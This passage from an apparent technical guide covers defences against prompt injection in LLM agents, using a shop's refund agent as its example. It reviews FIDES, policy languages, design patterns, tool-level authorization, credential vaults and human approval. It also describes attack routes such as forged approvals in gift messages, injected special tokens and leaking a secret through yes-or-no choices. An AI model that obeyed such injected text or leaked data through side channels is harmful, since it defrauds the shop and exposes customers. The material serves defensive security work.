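If the customer and the shop may read one value, and the courier and the shop may read another, only the shop may read a summary of both. FIDES can then require that a consequential call, such as a refund, use only trusted inputs, and that a message go only to people allowed to read everything in it.

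Unlike CaMeL, FIDES doesn't fix the whole plan in advance. Its planner sees trusted results directly and gets variable names in place of untrusted ones. When the planner needs information about an untrusted value, it can query a quarantined model, which picks an answer from a short list. An answer with *n* possible values carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which is too little to hold an injected instruction, though the answer can still be wrong.

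Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The basic planner in their comparison reads every tool result directly. The middle columns give the percentage of tasks each planner completed without an attack.

| Planner | Office | Travel | Banking | Team chat | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
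| FIDES, no policy checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

The policy checks stopped the attacks under both planners, and hiding untrusted values recovered part of the lost utility. A stronger reasoning model, o1, raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%. However, Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack targeted it, so their labels matched the test exactly. An operator has no such list and has to decide which fields an attacker could write to. The injection counts also exclude cases that they judged harmless or wrongly scored.

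FIDES does not track what an observer can learn from the agent's choices. If an agent contacts the courier only when a secret digit is even, the courier learns something about the digit without the message mentioning it. An eight-digit number has 100 million possibilities, so 27 such yes-or-no signals could reveal it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that such leaks can be efficient. Costa and colleagues accept the gap because closing it would block nearly every outgoing call after the agent had read anything confidential.

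### Policy languages for tool calls

A policy language lets an operator write rules about tool calls without redesigning the agent. According to *CapLite* (2026), Progent generates a policy from the user's request, checks every call against it and updates it after each successful call. In the AutoDojo tests, Progent reduced ordinary task completion by at most 7 percentage points, much less than CaMeL did, but adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini still succeeded 7.7% of the time.

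Rules can also depend on where data came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, which uses Datalog, a language for logical rules. One of its rules lets an agent read any file but blocks outgoing email once both untrusted text and sensitive data have entered the agent's context. The rule stopped all five attempts to steal data, while an instruction not to leak data stopped none of five. The sample is small, but the result fits the design because the rule does not depend on the model's judgement.

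According to *SPA* (2026), detailed policies make security depend on each tool's policy being correct and complete, whereas a simple label system applies one rule everywhere. If the shop adds a gift-card tool and forgets to write a policy for it, the refund policy won't protect the new tool.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can be reliably safe with current models. They propose six narrower designs on the principle that, once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The shop could apply the patterns as follows:

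| Pattern | Use in the refund agent | What an attacker can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never reads their results | Which listed action it picks |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of calls before reading the order | The arguments of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call sorts each complaint into a category | The category of the attacker's own complaint |
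| Dual LLM | The planner handles the gift message as a variable it cannot read | The contents of the variable |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Values inside the program |
| Context minimization | The server removes the customer's message before the model writes its final reply | The action chosen before the removal |

For a customer-service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector and context minimization, because the customer is the most likely attacker. These two designs are also the cheapest to build. They would suit a shop that handles a few standard requests, but an action selector would frustrate a customer whose problem is not among those requests.

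### Authorization at the tool

None of these designs can establish that a refund is due, because that depends on the shop's records. The refund function should therefore make the decision itself, whatever the agent says:

```text
refund(amount, reason):
  take the customer and the order from the login session
  lock the order's payment record
  refuse unless the order belongs to the customer
  refuse unless delivery took place in the last 30 days
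  refuse unless 0 < amount ≤ amount paid − refunds made or pending
  if the amount exceeds the automatic limit, ask an employee
  otherwise pay the original payment method and record the refund
```

Suppose the kettle cost $40 and the shop has already refunded $15. The function allows at most $25 more. The lock matters because an agent can send two $25 refund calls at once. Both could pass the check before either refund is recorded, and the shop would pay another $50. The lock makes the second call wait for the first to finish, and the second then fails because nothing is left to refund.

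With these checks, even a completely deceived model can refund only eligible orders and only to the people who paid for them. The shop can also cap each customer's automatic refunds to limit losses to customers who lie about a broken kettle.

The rules should also apply to any other software that can issue refunds. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) proposes enforcing data-flow policies in the underlying data systems, so that developers don't have to rebuild the policies for each agent.

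### Keeping credentials out of the model's context

The payment service accepts refunds from anyone who has the shop's key. If an attacker could extract the key from the agent, they could bypass the refund function. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a vault that prevents this. The agent names a connection, such as the payment service, and software outside the agent's environment adds the key to the outgoing request.

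Kenney and colleagues work for Corvic AI, which makes the vault. On 27 September 2026, they ran two experiments from inside its sandbox, one with a connection to GitHub and one with a connection to FRED, an economic data service. They defined the expected result of each probe in advance, and all 16 security probes passed:

- The sandbox had 20 environment variables, and none appeared to contain a credential. The probes also found nothing at 12 common storage locations.
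- A request to GitHub succeeded even though the code that sent it contained no credential.
- Three outside services that repeat back whatever they receive showed no credential. OpenAI's API, which the connections did not cover, reported that authentication was missing.
- Two addresses that can supply cloud credentials did not respond.

The FRED connection failed because the vault put the key in a header, while FRED requires it in the URL. Kenney and colleagues scored this separately as a configuration failure. Only the GitHub run showed the vault successfully using a credential while withholding it, so the FRED run is weaker evidence. They did not test redirects or a compromised destination, and they describe the study as a small functional check.

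They also scored eight threats by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. They judged that the vault reduced the score for a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but reduced the score for a connection with excessive permissions only from 20 to 15. A vault does not stop a deceived agent from requesting a refund that the key permits. The shop should therefore place the vault behind the refund function, so that the agent can't use the payment connection directly.

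### What human approval can catch

An employee who approves an agent's actions as a last check may know only what the agent reports. If the agent has treated a false record as true, as in the attacks by Choi and colleagues, an employee who trusts its summary makes the same mistake.

The server should instead build the approval screen from its own records. It should show the order, the amount, the destination and any earlier refunds, and quote the customer's claim with its author's name. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even an attentive person can miss data hidden in non-printing characters, so the server should remove or reveal them. A signed approval prevents anyone from changing the arguments afterwards.

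If 10 of every 1,000 refund requests are fraudulent, an employee who approves them all unread is right 99% of the time and has little reason to read them. Tallam and Miller propose three levels of control: allow low-risk reads after a basic check, ask for a light confirmation of changes within the user's own environment, and require stronger approval for irreversible actions. The shop could automate lookups and small refunds that pass every check, and require employee approval for large refunds.

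### A hardened refund agent

The shop can combine these measures without adopting CaMeL in full:

1. The server builds the model's request from an allowlist of browser fields and its own conversation records.
2. The customer selects an order, and the session stores the choice.
3. The lookup tool returns the item, dates, status and price. It leaves out the gift message, which the website can display without the model.
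4. The model proposes an amount and a reason, and the runtime accepts the call only if it came from the model's latest output.
5. The refund function applies its checks and sends large refunds to an employee.
6. The vault adds the payment key after the function has approved the refund.
7. A new model call, which sees only the result and the customer's language, writes the confirmation. The server removes links and remote images, which could carry data to an attacker.

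Task budgets limit the cost of the whole process. A gift message that forges a manager's approval now fails at the third step, because it never reaches the model. If a developer later adds the message to the lookup tool by mistake, the model may treat the approval as genuine, but the refund function still checks the payment record.

The ratings below are based on how each defence works and its test results. "Stops" means the defence prevents the attack if the operator implements it correctly. "Reduces" means it makes the attack less likely to succeed or limits the damage, and "leaves" means it has little or no effect.

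| Attack route | Safe tokenization | Server-built request | Role training and detectors | CaMeL-style separation | Checks in the refund function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real special tokens in a gift message | Stops | Leaves | Reduces | Stops | Reduces |
| Plain orders or imitation boundaries in a gift message | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces | Stops | Reduces |
| False facts in a gift message | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces | Reduces |
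| Attacker's account in a refund call | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces | Stops |
| Misleading tool description from the courier | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces | Leaves | Reduces |
| Injection in the customer's own message | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces | Leaves | Reduces |
| Invented messages or results in the history | Leaves | Stops | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces |
| Tool call sent straight to the runtime | Leaves | Stops | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces |
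| Overridden system prompt or settings | Leaves | Stops | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces |

The checks in the refund function are the only defence that helps against every attack route, because they do not depend on how the false request arose. They protect only refunds, though, so every other consequential tool needs equivalent checks. Human approval can reduce the harm from any of these attacks if the employee sees independent records.

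### Costs, and tasks that resist separation

Checks in the refund function run quickly because they need only a few database queries, but separating models adds more delay. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than filters and prompt-based defences because CaMeL writes programs that are longer than ordinary tool calls. Tallam and Miller estimate that a quarantined model could take more than ten seconds to read ten emails, based on GPT-4's response times of one to two seconds. Faster models or parallel calls would shorten the wait.

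A separate audit of each action also adds delay. In *LatentRiskBench* (2026), the median audit took 430 milliseconds and cost about $0.0028, but one in twenty took 1.9 seconds or more. That overhead would be acceptable before a refund but wasteful before every lookup. The researchers audited recorded actions, so they did not test how the delay affects a live agent.

Engineering work may be the larger burden. Developers have to label data sources, write a policy for each tool and update both when a tool changes. Tallam and Miller warn that an organisation with hundreds of APIs can end up with duplicate and inconsistent policies, and recommend keeping shared rules in one place.

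Strict separation becomes impractical when the agent has to read untrusted text to decide what to do. Costa and colleagues put 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 42.9% of its team-chat tasks in this category. A yes-or-no answer from a quarantined model is enough for some tasks of this kind, such as checking whether an email asks for a meeting, but not for doing everything on a to-do list that other people can edit.

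These open-ended requests are also the easiest to attack. In Ma and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the fixed attack succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside content, and at most 63.9% of the time on other tasks. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE held the rate to 11% or less for every type of task. But Progent and DRIFT often did so by allowing only tools that read data, so an agent cannot carry out a list of changes.

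For such work, the operator can limit what the agent can complete on its own. An agent that negotiates with the shop's suppliers has to read their emails and respond to what they say. The shop could let it draft replies and prepare payments, but require an employee to verify the account before any money moves.
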